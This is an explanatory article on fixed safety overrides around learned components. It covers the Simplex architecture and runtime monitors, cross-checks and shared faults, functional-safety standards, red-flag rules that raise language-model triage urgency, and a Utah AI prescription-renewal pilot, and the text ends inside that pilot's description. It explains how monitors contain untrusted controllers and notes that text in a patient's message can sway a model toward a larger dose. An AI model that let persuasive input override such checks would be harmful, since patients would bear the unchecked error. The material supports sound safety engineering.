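# Hardcoded safety overrides in autonomous software: red-flag rules, cross-checks and checks before an action takes effect

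## Fixed safety overrides: what they are and why they sit outside the learned model

A fixed safety override is a rule that can stop or replace an action that the rest of an autonomous system proposes. People write the rule, and training does not change it. These rules are used in clinical software, data-centre cooling, driverless cars, aircraft and securities trading, and more recently around language models that run computer commands. The idea is much older than machine learning. For example, a lift will not move while its doors are open, whichever button a passenger presses.

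Suppose a clinic uses a language model to draft prescriptions, and the model proposes 500 mg of an antibiotic per dose for a child. The model is a *learned component*, a part of the system whose behaviour comes from training on data. Its proposal is only text until the prescription reaches the pharmacy. That is *commit*, the moment when a proposed action takes effect outside the system.

The clinic runs a *post-check* between proposal and commit. This is a *deterministic* test of the proposed action, meaning that it always gives the same output for the same input. The test multiplies the child's weight by the highest dose the clinic permits per kilogram, say 25 mg, and compares the result with the proposed dose. For a 20 kg child the limit is 500 mg, so the prescription passes. A proposal of 510 mg would fail regardless of the model's reasoning.

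The clinic also keeps a list of *red flags*, conditions chosen in advance that trigger a fixed override regardless of the learned component's output. A recorded allergy to the drug is one. The clinic also runs a *cross-check*, which compares two separately obtained values or judgements and has a set response if they disagree. Here it compares the weight in the child's file with the weight a nurse measured that morning. If they differ by more than a tenth, the prescription goes to a pharmacist. This is *escalation*, which means handing a case to a person instead of acting on it.

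These rules vary in strictness. The allergy rule is a *hard block*, which neither the model nor the prescriber can dismiss. A notice that the child took a similar drug last month is a *soft warning*, which the prescriber can dismiss. If the allergy database is down, the software can either send the prescription unchecked or refuse it. A system that refuses whenever it cannot complete a check *fails closed*.

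A check can err by letting a dangerous action through (a *missed hazard*) or by blocking a safe one (a *false stop*), as may happen when the file still lists an allergy that a specialist has since ruled out. Worse, a single error, called a *shared fault*, can defeat two checks at once. Such faults often lie in an input that both checks use. Suppose somebody has left the clinic's scale in pounds. The scale shows 44 for the 20 kg child, and the nurse enters 44 kg. The weight in the file came from the same scale on an earlier visit, so the two match and the cross-check passes. The post-check then computes a ceiling of 1,100 mg and passes a dose of 1,000 mg, twice what the child should get.

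### The Simplex architecture

When the prescription rules block a prescription, leaving it unsent is usually safe for an hour or two, but a moving vehicle rarely has an option like that. Control engineers usually handle this with the *Simplex architecture*, which dates from the 1990s. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2017) describes its classic form, which has three parts. An advanced controller runs the machine in normal conditions. It performs well, but nobody has verified it, and it may be a neural network. A much simpler baseline controller only has to keep the machine within a region of safe operation. A monitor reads the machine's state and switches control to the baseline controller when the machine is about to leave that region. Engineers certify the baseline controller and the monitor in advance.

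One control cycle, in the version that Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, set out as an algorithm, runs as follows:

1. The advanced controller proposes a command.
2. The monitor uses a model of the machine to predict the state this command would lead to.
3. The monitor tests whether the baseline controller could still keep the machine safe from that state onwards.
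4. If so, the command goes through unaltered. If not, the baseline controller's command goes through in its place.

In the third step, the monitor has to test whether the system could still avoid a collision after carrying out the command. Suppose a car is 20 m from a wall, moving at 13 m/s, with brakes that can slow it by 5 m/s every second. Its stopping distance is v²/2a, or 16.9 m, so it can still stop. The advanced controller then proposes to accelerate at 3 m/s² for one second. That would leave the car 5.5 m from the wall, moving at 16 m/s and needing 25.6 m to stop. A check that only looked for a collision in the next state would pass this command, because the car would not yet have hit the wall. Hobbs and colleagues therefore distinguish the *constraint set* (states in which the car has not hit the wall) from the smaller *safe set* (states from which it can still avoid hitting it).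 This car is in the safe set if v² ≤ 2ad, where a is the braking deceleration and d is the distance left.

The safety proof assumes that the car starts in the safe set. At each step the car receives either a command that the monitor has just found to keep it in the safe set, or the braking command, which keeps it there by construction. So it never leaves. The proof holds for any advanced controller, whether a neural network, a human driver or a random number generator, but it depends on the model of the machine. If the road is icy, a = 5 is false and the guarantee no longer holds.

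A filter that only refused commands would not have stopped this car in time. If the filter blocks the acceleration command and sends nothing else, the car keeps rolling at 13 m/s, and a second later it has 7 m left but needs 16.9 m to stop. Refusing a command is enough when doing nothing is safe, which is roughly the case when a prescription isn't sent or a file isn't deleted. Simplex needs a second controller to replace the command it rejects.

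Hobbs and colleagues describe gentler filters that search for the safe command closest to the proposed one, usually by minimising the squared difference between the two subject to safety constraints. For the car, over the same one-second step, that command is to brake at about 3.6 m/s², where Simplex would brake at the full 5 m/s². The intervention is smoother but requires more computation and more mathematics to verify. A plain switch can also chatter, flipping between controllers and wearing out the machinery, so some designs latch, keeping the baseline controller in charge until a release condition holds, such as an operator handing control back.

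Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, built a version of the Simplex architecture for neural networks, which they treat as untrustworthy by definition. Their design splits one computer into two isolated domains. The neural controller runs under Linux in one, while sensing, actuation, the monitor and the safe controller run in the other, so the network's commands can reach the motors only through the protected domain. The monitor can also treat a missed deadline as a fault, which is useful because neural networks on ordinary accelerators sometimes produce their output late. They tested the design on a rotary inverted pendulum (a motor-driven arm that balances a pole upright) and on a small rover with a camera and a laser scanner. In both, the fallback contained the learned component's faults.

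The hard part of classic Simplex is proving in advance that the baseline controller is safe. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) points out that there is no direct method for doing this for machines with nonlinear dynamics, and presents a *black-box* variant that doesn't need the proof. At each step, the unverified baseline controller takes the advanced controller's proposed command and builds a whole plan that starts with it, such as "accelerate for one second, then brake to a standstill and stay there". The monitor checks the complete plan by simulating it or, if there are disturbances to allow for, by computing every state the machine might reach. If the plan keeps the machine safe indefinitely, the monitor stores it and executes its first command. If the plan is unsafe or the check takes too long, the monitor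 discards it and executes the next command of the last plan that passed. The monitor therefore always has a checked plan in storage, and the machine can be safe even though neither controller has been verified.

Mehmood and colleagues prove that the machine stays safe whatever either controller outputs, provided that it starts with a safe plan and the monitor accepts only safe ones. They note that this guarantee is easy to meet, since a monitor that rejected every new plan would satisfy it. They therefore also prove that the advanced controller keeps full control if its commands always leave a way to recover, the baseline controller always finds a safe plan where one exists, and the monitor accepts every safe plan. Real components will meet these conditions only approximately, so the monitor will sometimes override the advanced controller unnecessarily. In simulation, they sent fifteen aircraft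 across a circle at once under neural-network control. The aircraft had a collision without the monitor, but with it all fifteen crossed while keeping 1,500 feet apart. The method needs an accurate model of the machine, though Mehmood and colleagues reply that conventional control theory needs one too.

### The case for keeping the rules outside

Simplex shows that separation is possible, but not that it is better than training the learned component to avoid the hazards by itself. Developers do that training as well, and a separate rule isn't meant to replace it. The main argument for a separate rule is that people can find out more about how it will behave than about how the learned component will.

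**Testing cannot rule out rare failures.** If a system fails at a constant rate of p per hour, the chance that it runs for t hours without failing is e^(−pt). To claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is below p, the test must be long enough that a system failing at rate p would have only a 5% chance of finishing without a failure. Setting e^(−pt) = 0.05 gives t ≈ 3/p. For a rate of one failure in a thousand hours, that is 3,000 hours, or about four months. In commercial aviation, catastrophic failures must be rarer than about one in a billion flight hours, which would take 3 billion hours of failure-free testing to show. That is about 340,000 years for one copy of the system, or 340 years for a thousand copies, and any software update would restart the test.

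In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli made a similar calculation for NASA. At a target of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions, a tester would wait 1.14 million years to see one failure with one copy of the software running, or 114 years with ten thousand. They also examined whether finding and fixing bugs would reach the target sooner. In one experimental program, removing bugs had cut the failure probability per input from 0.98 to 0.0008. If that trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 bugs, but finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years.

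This limit is looser for some systems than for others. Butler and Finelli's figures show that a system that handles one input a day, and can be tested at a tenth of a second per input, needs only 1.3 years of testing, while a flight controller needs a million years. Software that renews prescriptions is closer to the one-input-a-day system, so it makes more sense to count its decisions than its hours. The same formula then requires 3 million correct decisions to bound the error rate at one in a million. Running that many is feasible, but it is much harder to know that all of them were correct, on cases that resemble real patients. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) made this point in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, looking back on their 1993 paper. Simulation had made far longer tests practical, so the doubt was now whether the test set-up, and the reference used to mark each answer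 right or wrong, could be trusted. They thought the basic message still held, but called it absurd to claim one numerical limit for all systems.

**People can inspect a short rule, and sometimes prove it correct.** The dose ceiling is one multiplication and one comparison, which a pharmacist can read. The car's braking test has a proof a few lines long. Hobbs and colleagues argue that a safety mechanism is generally easier to verify than the controller it guards, because it can ignore performance. They also argue that it gets no harder to verify as the controller grows more complex.

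This premise depends heavily on the overrides being short, though. Hobbs and colleagues describe aircraft with separate overrides for avoiding the ground, other aircraft and forbidden airspace. Each is simple, but two can trigger at once and require incompatible manoeuvres. Engineers must then verify the logic that chooses between them, which may let the aircraft enter forbidden airspace to avoid hitting the ground. A few hundred rules could easily form a system that nobody understands, even if each rule is readable.

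**Retraining and persuasive input do not change the rule.** ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) warns in its introduction that continuous improvement of a model undermines earlier verification, because the model's behaviour drifts away from the behaviour that people tested. An external rule does not change when the learned component does, so engineers need not verify it again. Text can also sway a language model. A sentence in a patient's message might lead the model to propose a larger dose, but it cannot stop a separate program from finding that a dose of 1,000 exceeds a limit of 500. This is one reason developers of software agents place approval rules between the model and the commands it issues. The rule's inputs are not protected in the same way. An input that changes the patient's weight on file also changes the dose limit, and people with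 the right access can always edit the rule itself.

If these premises hold, the very long test can be broken into two that are much shorter. Suppose testing bounds the learned component at one hazardous proposal per 100,000 hours. By the same formula that takes 300,000 clean hours, or 125 days with a hundred copies. Suppose 30,000 trial hazards, all of them caught, bound the override's misses at one in 10,000. Multiplying the two gives one uncaught hazard per billion hours. (This is a little generous, since each bound has its own 5% chance of being wrong.)

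The multiplication is valid only if the override's misses are unrelated to the circumstances in which the learned component errs. Butler and Finelli challenge this assumption for separately written programs run side by side, which engineers had hoped would provide extreme reliability. They argue that nobody can assume such programs fail independently, or establish it by experiment at these failure rates. So the billion-hour figure is an aspiration unless there is some other reason to believe in independence. An override with a proof, like the car's, largely avoids the problem, because within the model used in the proof it has no misses that could correlate with the learned component's errors.

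### Objections

The most common complaint about fixed rules, that they cover only the hazards somebody foresaw, is true. The dose ceiling, for example, does nothing about a prescription for the wrong child. This is a reason not to rely on rules alone, but hardly a reason to do without them. A well-chosen rule names a dangerous state, whatever its cause. "Never command a state from which the car cannot stop" applies whether the cause is a software bug, a misread map, a reckless driver or something nobody has thought of. Learned components also have their own version of the weakness. ISO/IEC note that if the training data leave out important cases, the resulting model is incorrect, and that further training on common cases can push it away from rare but critical ones. A learned component may well generalise to some hazards that no rule lists, which is a good reason to train it for safety too.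 Hobbs and colleagues similarly argue that an override adds confidence but does not replace the need for some confidence in the controller underneath.

A harder problem is that rules often depend on learned perception. "Brake if a pedestrian is in the lane" is a fixed rule, but if a neural network decides what counts as a pedestrian, the rule is only as reliable as the network. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting a Simplex layer around large models in vehicles and robots, but acknowledges that sensor noise, partial views and unfamiliar conditions inevitably carry over into the symbols that the rules use.

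Where a hazard can be measured directly, a safety override can act on the measurement instead of a model's prediction. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) describes such a design for refuelling ships with compressed hydrogen. Machine-learning models estimate the size of a leak and forecast how the gas will spread, so that operators can act early. A separate emergency shutdown, which has no learned component, reads the gas sensors directly and closes the valves when hydrogen reaches the lowest concentration that can burn (4% in air). If the forecast is badly wrong, operators lose their early warning, but the valves still close at that threshold.

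A gas sensor can measure hydrogen, but no comparable instrument measures whether an object is a pedestrian, and Flehmig and colleagues concede that conventional controllers may not handle images reliably. Zheng and colleagues propose that perception software report "unknown" when it is operating outside the conditions it was designed for, so that downstream rules do not treat a guess as a fact. A rule that receives "unknown" can then fail closed, blocking the action. This works only if the network's uncertainty estimate is sound, so it does not help when the network is confident and wrong. The objection that fixed rules still depend on a learned model therefore seems to hold, at least in part, for camera-based systems.

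### What the standards bodies recommend

ISO/IEC published their document, known as TR 5469, in January 2024. It is a technical report, so it offers guidance and sets no requirements. Its scope explicitly includes using non-AI safety functions to keep AI-controlled equipment safe, and its chapter on control measures has sections on switching mechanisms, on supervision that holds a system within safe limits, and on redundancy. Egawa and Mariani (2022), in *Functional Safety and AI technologies*, summarised the corresponding patterns while the report was still a draft:

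- A backup built with non-AI techniques takes over when a detector finds unsafe conditions. It may perform worse than the AI, and it may simply do nothing, if doing nothing is safe.
- A supervisor with constraints limits the AI to a safe subset of actions.
- Where neither a backup nor known limits exist, several learned components run in parallel and a voter combines their outputs.

The backup is close to Simplex, and the supervisor is close to a filter. In the draft, voting is the option left when the other two are unavailable, which fits the argument for separation.

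The report also grades systems by how much the AI matters to safety, from A1, where it makes automated decisions inside a safety system, to D, where it is not part of the safety function and cannot affect it. On Flehmig and colleagues' reading, existing safety engineering is sufficient at level D, even for AI that existing methods cannot verify. This gives developers a practical reason to keep the AI separate from the safety function. Flehmig and colleagues designed the hydrogen system to qualify for level D, and because the shutdown was independent of the AI, they did not need to build a backup for it. They describe the report as an initial guide with gaps.

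A successor, TS 22440, was still under development in October 2026, according to Flehmig and colleagues. ISO/IEC registered *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 1* in May 2024 with the subtitle "Requirements", which suggests firmer content than the report's. The comment period on a draft of Part 3, which contains worked examples, closed in April 2026. According to BSI, the British standards body, the scope again includes conventional safety functions that keep an AI system safe, and specialists in AI and in functional safety are drafting the series together.

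### Two checks and their shared faults

A designer with two checks must decide what happens when only one flags an action. Suppose each check misses 10% of hazards and wrongly flags 2% of safe actions, and their errors are independent.

If the system stops when either check flags an action, a hazard gets through only when both checks miss it, which happens 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, of the time. False stops rise to 1 − 0.98², or 3.96%, because both checks must pass a safe action. If the system stops only when both checks flag an action, missed hazards rise to 1 − 0.9², or 19%, and false stops fall to 0.02², or 0.04%. The last column below applies these rates to 10,000 proposed actions, of which 100 are hazardous.

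| Arrangement | Missed hazards | False stops | Out of 10,000 actions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One check alone | 10% | 2% | 10 missed, 198 falsely stopped |
| Stop if either objects | 1% | 3.96% | 1 missed, 392 falsely stopped |
| Stop only if both object | 19% | 0.04% | 19 missed, 4 falsely stopped |

Requiring both checks to flag a hazard before the system stops catches fewer hazards than using one check alone, which is easy to overlook because adding a check sounds safer. This arrangement makes sense where false stops are the main danger. Stopping when either check flags a hazard makes sense where an unnecessary stop does little harm. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of lift doors, where failing to detect a person in the doorway is very bad, but a lift that stays put for no reason sends people to the stairs. But with 392 false stops for every 99 hazards caught, staff may start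 to dismiss stops without investigating them, if the system lets them.

Now add a shared fault that blinds both checks in 5% of hazards. Stopping on either objection then misses all of that 5%, plus 1% of the remaining 95%: 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 5.95%. That is almost six times the figure for independent checks. (This assumes that the 10% miss rate applies to the other 95% of hazards. If the 10% already included the shared fault, the answer would be about 5.3%.)

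Adding or improving checks barely helps when they all miss the same 5% of cases. A third, equally good check lowers the total miss rate from 5.95% to 5.1%. Keeping two checks but cutting each one's miss rate on the other cases from 10% to 1% lowers the total to 5.01%. Halving the shared 5% lowers it to 3.5%. Once two reasonable checks are in place, engineers should probably work next on finding out what the checks have in common.

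Egawa and Mariani list ways to make redundant learned components differ: separate teams, separate labelling rules, different training data, different hardware and different sensors. Butler and Finelli's doubts apply here too, since separate teams can misread the same specification in the same way. Different sensors seem the most dependable of these for faults that enter through a common input. In the clinic, weighing the child on a second scale, or comparing the weight with what is plausible at the child's age, would expose the mix-up between pounds and kilograms, while a third rule that read the same file would miss it.

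## Medical triage software: red-flag rules that overrule a language model

Triage means sorting patients by how urgently they need care. Nurses do it when patients arrive at an emergency department, and software now does it for messages that patients send from home. Each patient gets a level on a short scale, such as "routine", "see a doctor today" or "emergency". *Under-triage* means assigning a less urgent level than the case needs, and *over-triage* means assigning a more urgent one.

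A message from someone who may be having a heart attack can't wait the way a doubtful prescription can, so the safe response to doubt in triage is to raise the urgency. Red-flag rules in triage software therefore tend only to raise the level the language model proposes. On a scale from 0 (routine) to 2 (emergency), the model proposes a level m, the rules compute a level r (0 if no red flag is present), and the software uses whichever is higher, max(m, r). If the model proposes 0 for a message about chest pain and breathlessness, and a rule assigns 2 to that combination, the patient gets 2. If the model proposes 2 and no rule fires, the patient still gets 2, because the lack of a match only means that nobody listed this danger. Adding such a rule can't increase under-triage or reduce over-triage.

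*KinyaMed* (2026) describes a system that uses red-flag rules and a language model to sort patients' cases into a queue. The rules run before the model, and certain terms force the top urgency level regardless of the model's output. The database rejects any record in which the rules have lowered a patient's urgency, so a programming mistake cannot make them do so unnoticed. This check does not catch a rule that should have fired but didn't. Cases that the model declines, or answers with too little confidence, go behind the critical cases but ahead of the urgent and routine ones, because a lack of information about a patient isn't evidence that the patient is safe.

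Some developers keep the model out of emergencies. In a talk summarised in AI Engineer's *Guardrails First* (2026), Rashi Agrawal of the digital-health company Hinge Health described software in which code checks every message before the conversational model receives it. If the code finds an emergency, it routes the patient to an emergency or crisis line and does not pass the message to the model. Recognising emergencies reliably is the hard part, and the talk did not explain how the code does it.

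### A toxic drug level rated routine

A prototype that drafts care plans for pharmacists shows in unusual detail why developers add such rules. It has six language-model agents, including one that drafts the plan and another that reviews it for reasons to object. At first, the reviewer's verdict alone set the urgency: green for agreement, yellow for a judgement call, and red for dissent or missing data.

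One of the invented test patients is an 82-year-old man with heart failure who takes digoxin, a heart drug whose toxic dose is close to its useful dose. His blood level is 2.1 ng/mL, just above the usual range of 0.5 to 2.0. His potassium is low, which makes digoxin more dangerous. He is nauseous and confused, his heart rate is 52, and he sees halos and a yellow tint. These are classic signs of digoxin poisoning. In 6 of 16 runs the reviewer agreed with the care plan, which on that colour scheme meant green. (The developer's failure register gives the original rating as yellow, meaning routine review, while the log of a full run shows green before the new rule applied.)

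In the logged run, the care plan identified the poisoning and recommended considering the antidote, so the reviewer had little to object to. But agreement with a plan is not evidence that the patient can wait. Under this design, a better plan would draw fewer objections and so lower the same patient's urgency rating. The developer later recorded this happening with another high-risk patient, whose improved care plan led to a green rating.

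The fix was a fixed rule that reads the patient's record directly and ignores everything the agents write:

1. It searches the medication list for digoxin or warfarin, a blood thinner.
2. It compares the latest blood result with a threshold, which for digoxin is 2.0 ng/mL.
3. It searches the record for symptom words such as "nausea" and "yellow", and the medication list for drugs that interact.
4. A toxic level together with a symptom forces red. Any one finding alone forces at least yellow.

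The man with digoxin poisoning now gets red in every run. With a blood level of 1.9, he would be guaranteed only yellow. The developer notes that poisoning can occur below 2.0 when potassium is low, but the formula doesn't include potassium. The log also doesn't list his slow heart rate among the matched symptoms, perhaps because the record stores it as a number and the rule searches text. In the published specification, the pseudocode requires a toxic level and a symptom for red, but the summary table also requires an interacting drug. This patient takes interacting drugs, so he gets red under either version, but another patient might not.

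The developer ran the system 81 times, but on only four invented patients, so the runs show that the rule is repeatable but provide very little evidence about its error rate. They do give a good reason to keep the model's judgement. In one set of runs, the fixed rules alone would have given two of the four patients a lower rating than the full system did with the reviewer's verdict. One of these patients had 24-day-old laboratory results and a pending dose increase, and the reviewer's dissent changed the rating from green to red.

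### How often models miss emergencies

A red-flag rule can add more when the model misses more emergencies on its own, and 2026 measurements of those misses disagree widely. The worst figure comes from a test of ChatGPT Health, a consumer tool that OpenAI launched in January 2026. Researchers gave it 60 cases written by clinicians, each under 16 conditions, for 960 responses in total. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* reports that the tool under-triaged 52% of emergencies, including cases of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* cautions that the test covered a single point in time and that updates may change the result. *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test* (Jia, Omar and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite tendency in a tool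 for physicians, as its title indicates.

General-purpose models did better on questions about breathing problems. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports under-triage in 4 of 50 high-risk answers from ChatGPT-5.5, 8 of 50 from Gemini 3.5 Flash and 11 of 50 from Grok 4.1. In a small feasibility study, *The Potential of Large Language Models in Gynecologic Oncology Telephone Triage*, three models identified every urgent case among cancer patients. When they misjudged less urgent cases, they often over-triaged them.

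The scoring method can hide a serious problem. *IyawoBench v2.0* (Gabriel and Olawuyi, 2026) tested three models on 200 invented cases of feverish illness, based on statistics from 1,200 real visits to Nigerian health centres. Of the invented cases, 100 needed immediate referral, 60 needed same-day referral, and the health centre could treat the other 40. The benchmark's original safety score counted an emergency as safely handled unless the model chose "treat here", and all three models scored 100%. But Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, had downgraded 77 of the 100 emergencies to same-day referral.

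The two larger models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.3 70B, rated all 100 emergencies correctly. Claude also rated 51 of the 60 same-day cases as emergencies, and referred 19 of the 40 patients who needed no referral. Llama 3.3 70B raised 34 of the same-day cases and lowered 21 to "treat here", so a perfect score on emergencies did not rule out under-triage one level down. (Gabriel and Olawuyi also sort the models into named failure modes, but some of those labels contradict their own definitions, so the raw counts are a better guide.)

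These tests mostly give the model a complete description at once, but in a real triage conversation the facts emerge gradually. *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (Srirag, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, at five points in each of 425 simulated and 50 clinician-written conversations. It scored agreement with the correct triage level on a scale where 1 is perfect, 0 is what chance would produce, and larger errors lower the score more. Given complete records, the best model scored 0.701. On 50 of the simulated conversations, where models and clinicians could choose when to commit to a level, the best model scored 0.295 and three clinicians scored 0.887 or higher.

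The models seemed to settle on a triage level from the patient's opening complaint. Deleting the opening changed their accuracy throughout the conversation, while deleting later exchanges made almost no difference. Yet the later exchanges contained useful information that models could find. When Srirag and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 and Claude to list red flags from them, the two models agreed on an average of 3.8 per conversation in the most urgent simulated cases. Even so, the four open-weight models, whose probabilities the researchers could read, gave the correct level a lower probability as the conversation went on.

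If models can find warning signs but fail to act on them, the model could list the signs and a fixed rule could determine what they imply. The evidence for this is suggestive rather than conclusive, because the red-flag lists and the probabilities came from different models. The least urgent simulated conversations still averaged 1.8 agreed red flags each, so a rule that fired on any single flag would send many people with minor complaints to the emergency department.

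Making a model more repeatable doesn't turn it into a fixed rule. Harada (2026), in *Safety Audit of a Large Language Model for Lay Self-Triage*, ran a commercial model on Japanese symptom descriptions with settings that make its answers nearly identical from run to run. The answers became more consistent, but the model still under-triaged red-flag cases.

Wording also affects triage by language models, at least older ones. *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-4o matched physicians' majority decisions 91.7% of the time, slightly more often than individual physicians did, but that its agreement fell by ten percentage points when the same patient wrote in more colourful language. Like several of the other studies, it found that models recommended unnecessary care more often than physicians did. One-way rules are of limited help with such models because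 they only correct under-triage.

### Comparisons with and without fixed rules

Noora Health, which handles questions about maternal and newborn care in India, provides the closest thing to a controlled comparison. Its first system gave a language model a flat list of danger signs and let it decide which messages were emergencies. In the second, the model only extracts symptoms and patient details, using a vocabulary that clinicians wrote, and a deterministic rule engine decides whether the message is an emergency. *Auditable Emergency Triage for Maternal and Newborn Care in India* (2026) reports that recall, the share of real emergencies that the system flagged, rose from 0.565 to 0.810. The F1 score, which combines recall with precision (the share of flagged messages that were real emergencies), rose from 0.606 to 0.702.

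Precision, calculated from those two figures as F1 × recall / (2 × recall − F1), fell slightly, from about 65% to 62%. For every 100 real emergencies, the old system caught about 56 and raised 30 false alarms, while the new one caught 81, missed 19 and raised 50 false alarms. Catching about 25 more emergencies with 20 more false alarms seems a very good result, but it doesn't show how much the rules contributed, because the extraction step changed too. It also doesn't show what the rules would add as an override on top of the model's verdict, because here they replaced that verdict.

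*ALLMTS* (2026) separates the effect of medical guidelines from the effect of a fixed decision rule by comparing three versions of a triage system. In the first, a language model answers a guideline's questions, and the first positive answer determines the patient's urgency level. In the second, the model receives the same guideline but chooses the level directly. The third has no guideline. The three versions chose the right level in 98%, 94% and 44% of cases in one set of results, and in 95%, 91% and 49% in another. Most of the improvement therefore came from the guideline. The fixed rule added about four points, mainly by reducing over-triage, and under-triage hardly changed.

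Writing a rule into a prompt is also different from running it in code. In a preregistered experiment on 450 patient messages, researchers instructed four open models to search each message for a list of danger words before judging it. The share of hazards detected fell from 46.7% to 11.0% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 85.7% to 52.3% for Qwen3 8B, the two small models. It barely changed for the two larger models. None of the experiment's several arms used a fixed rule to overrule the model's answer.

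A direct test would give the same messages to the same model with and without a one-way override. Nobody seems to have published such a test at any scale. The digoxin case is a small version, with one invented patient and a rule the developer wrote with him in mind. Without the rule, he got green in 6 of 16 runs, and with it he never would.

### When the rule reads what the model wrote

Noora Health's clinicians can inspect each stage of a wrong decision to see whether the software mistranslated the message, extracted the wrong symptoms, misjudged the patient's circumstances or lacked a rule. They have added 48 rules since the system went live, but new rules fix only the last of these faults. If a mother writes that her baby has stopped feeding and the model leaves that out of its list of symptoms, even a correct rule about babies who stop feeding will not fire.

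Suppose a model under-triages 16 of every 100 emergencies, and a rule catches 95% of the emergencies whose symptoms reach it. If the rule reads the original messages and its errors are unrelated to the model's, an average of only 0.8 emergencies get past both. If the rule instead reads the model's list of symptoms, and the model got half of those 16 cases wrong because it overlooked the decisive symptom, the rule cannot catch those eight. It also misses an average of 0.4 of the other eight, so 8.4 emergencies get past both, about ten times as many.

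The digoxin rule avoids this by taking the blood level straight from the record. That works when the deciding fact is a number in a database and the number is correct and recent (this patient's results were 26 days old). But a message from home usually contains only words. A keyword search on the original text doesn't depend on the model, but it will miss misspellings and unusual descriptions, and a crude one will flag "no chest pain". Using both the model and a keyword search, and taking the higher of the two urgency levels, seems better than using either alone, though it will cause more false alarms.

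### The price of false alarms

Most messages to a triage service are not emergencies, so even a good rule produces mostly false alarms. If 1% of 10,000 messages are emergencies, a rule with 95% sensitivity (it fires on 95% of emergencies) catches 95 of the 100 and misses 5. If its specificity is 90%, it stays silent on 90% of the other 9,900 messages and fires wrongly on 990. Staff must handle 1,085 alarms, of which about one in eleven is real. The table shows how strongly the share of real alarms depends on specificity and on how common emergencies are.

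| Emergencies among 10,000 messages | Specificity | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Alarms that are real |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 90% | 95 | 5 | 990 | 9% |
| 100 | 99% | 95 | 5 | 99 | 49% |
| 1,000 | 90% | 950 | 50 | 900 | 51% |

Even the first row overstates the benefit of an override, because the model would have caught most of those 95 emergencies anyway. If the model alone misses 8 in 100, as ChatGPT-5.5 did on high-risk breathing questions, the rule catches at most about 7.6 more, again assuming unrelated errors. That is up to 130 false alarms for each additional emergency, or about eleven hours of a nurse's time at five minutes per alarm. That time is arguably worth spending to catch a heart attack, but only if the nurse still takes alarms seriously after so many false ones.

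False alarms also accumulate as people add rules. If each of 48 rules independently misfired on 0.5% of harmless messages, together they would flag 1 − 0.995⁴⁸, or 21%, of those messages. Adding rules feels safe because a new one-way rule can't make the software miss an emergency it used to catch, and each addition looks harmless when tested alone. Noora Health's nurses can report false alarms as well as missed emergencies, which gives the clinicians some basis for removing or narrowing a rule. The digoxin rules limit the harm from false alarms by requiring more evidence for red than for yellow.

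Over-triage can harm the patients it is meant to protect. *Agentic AI for Clinical Urgency Mapping and Queue Optimization* (Gupta, Kumar and Dang, 2026) simulated an Indian hospital clinic with 368 patients and six doctors. The AI system kept reassessing people in the queue and upgraded about 30% of them. The high-urgency group grew from 36 patients to about 178, and its average wait was 52 minutes, compared with one minute under static rules that assigned urgency once, on arrival. Critical patients waited 7.5 minutes instead of 0.9. The simulation treated the upgrades as correct, and the static rules never identified the additional critical patients, so the longer waits don't prove that the AI system was worse overall. They do show that upgrading patients without adding doctors mostly changes who waits.

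How much over-triage to accept depends on the clinic. Gabriel and Olawuyi scored their models under several sets of penalties. When missed emergencies carried a very high penalty and referrals a low one, a rule that immediately sent every patient to hospital beat all three language models. When hospitals were close to full, Llama 3.1 8B scored best, even though it had downgraded 77 of the 100 emergencies.

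## Utah's AI prescription renewals: record checks and mandatory referral to a physician

Since January 2026, Utah residents have been able to ask Doctronic, a company that runs a medical chatbot, to renew an existing prescription for $4. The software makes this treatment decision itself, whereas a one-way triage rule can move a patient up the queue but leaves treatment to a nurse or doctor. If a request looks doubtful, the software must refer it to a physician.

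Utah law normally reserves prescribing for licensed professionals. In 2024 the legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can relax such rules for a limited period so that a company can test a product under supervision. The *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets the terms of this pilot. The parties signed it in October 2025, although "draft" remains in the title. Schedule B is Doctronic's description of the workflow and safeguards, which the contract obliges the company to follow.

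### One renewal, step by step

Suppose a woman takes 10 mg of lisinopril a day for high blood pressure, and her prescription has run out. Under Schedule B, her request goes through six steps:

1. She opens a free account, and an outside company verifies her identity to a level that US federal guidelines define. This also keeps one person from collecting several refills under several accounts.
2. She photographs her pill bottle or an old label. Image-recognition software reads the drug, the dose and the patient's name, and compares the name with her verified identity.
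3. The software queries Surescripts, a network that supplies records of the prescriptions pharmacies have filled, and looks for a newer prescription than the one on the label.
4. The chatbot takes a medical history. It asks what the drug is for, whether it is working, and about side effects, other medicines, allergies, symptoms, recent illnesses and any blood tests she should have had.
5. The AI applies clinical guidelines to what it has gathered, and either approves a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a physician.
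6. An approved renewal goes to the pharmacy she has chosen. In the pilot's first phase, a physician reviews it before it goes.

A renewal takes effect when the software sends it to the pharmacy. A pharmacist can still intervene after that, because the software must mark each renewal as AI-generated and pharmacists may refer any of them to a Doctronic physician. This gives patients some protection before they take the drug, but it depends on a busy pharmacist noticing a problem.

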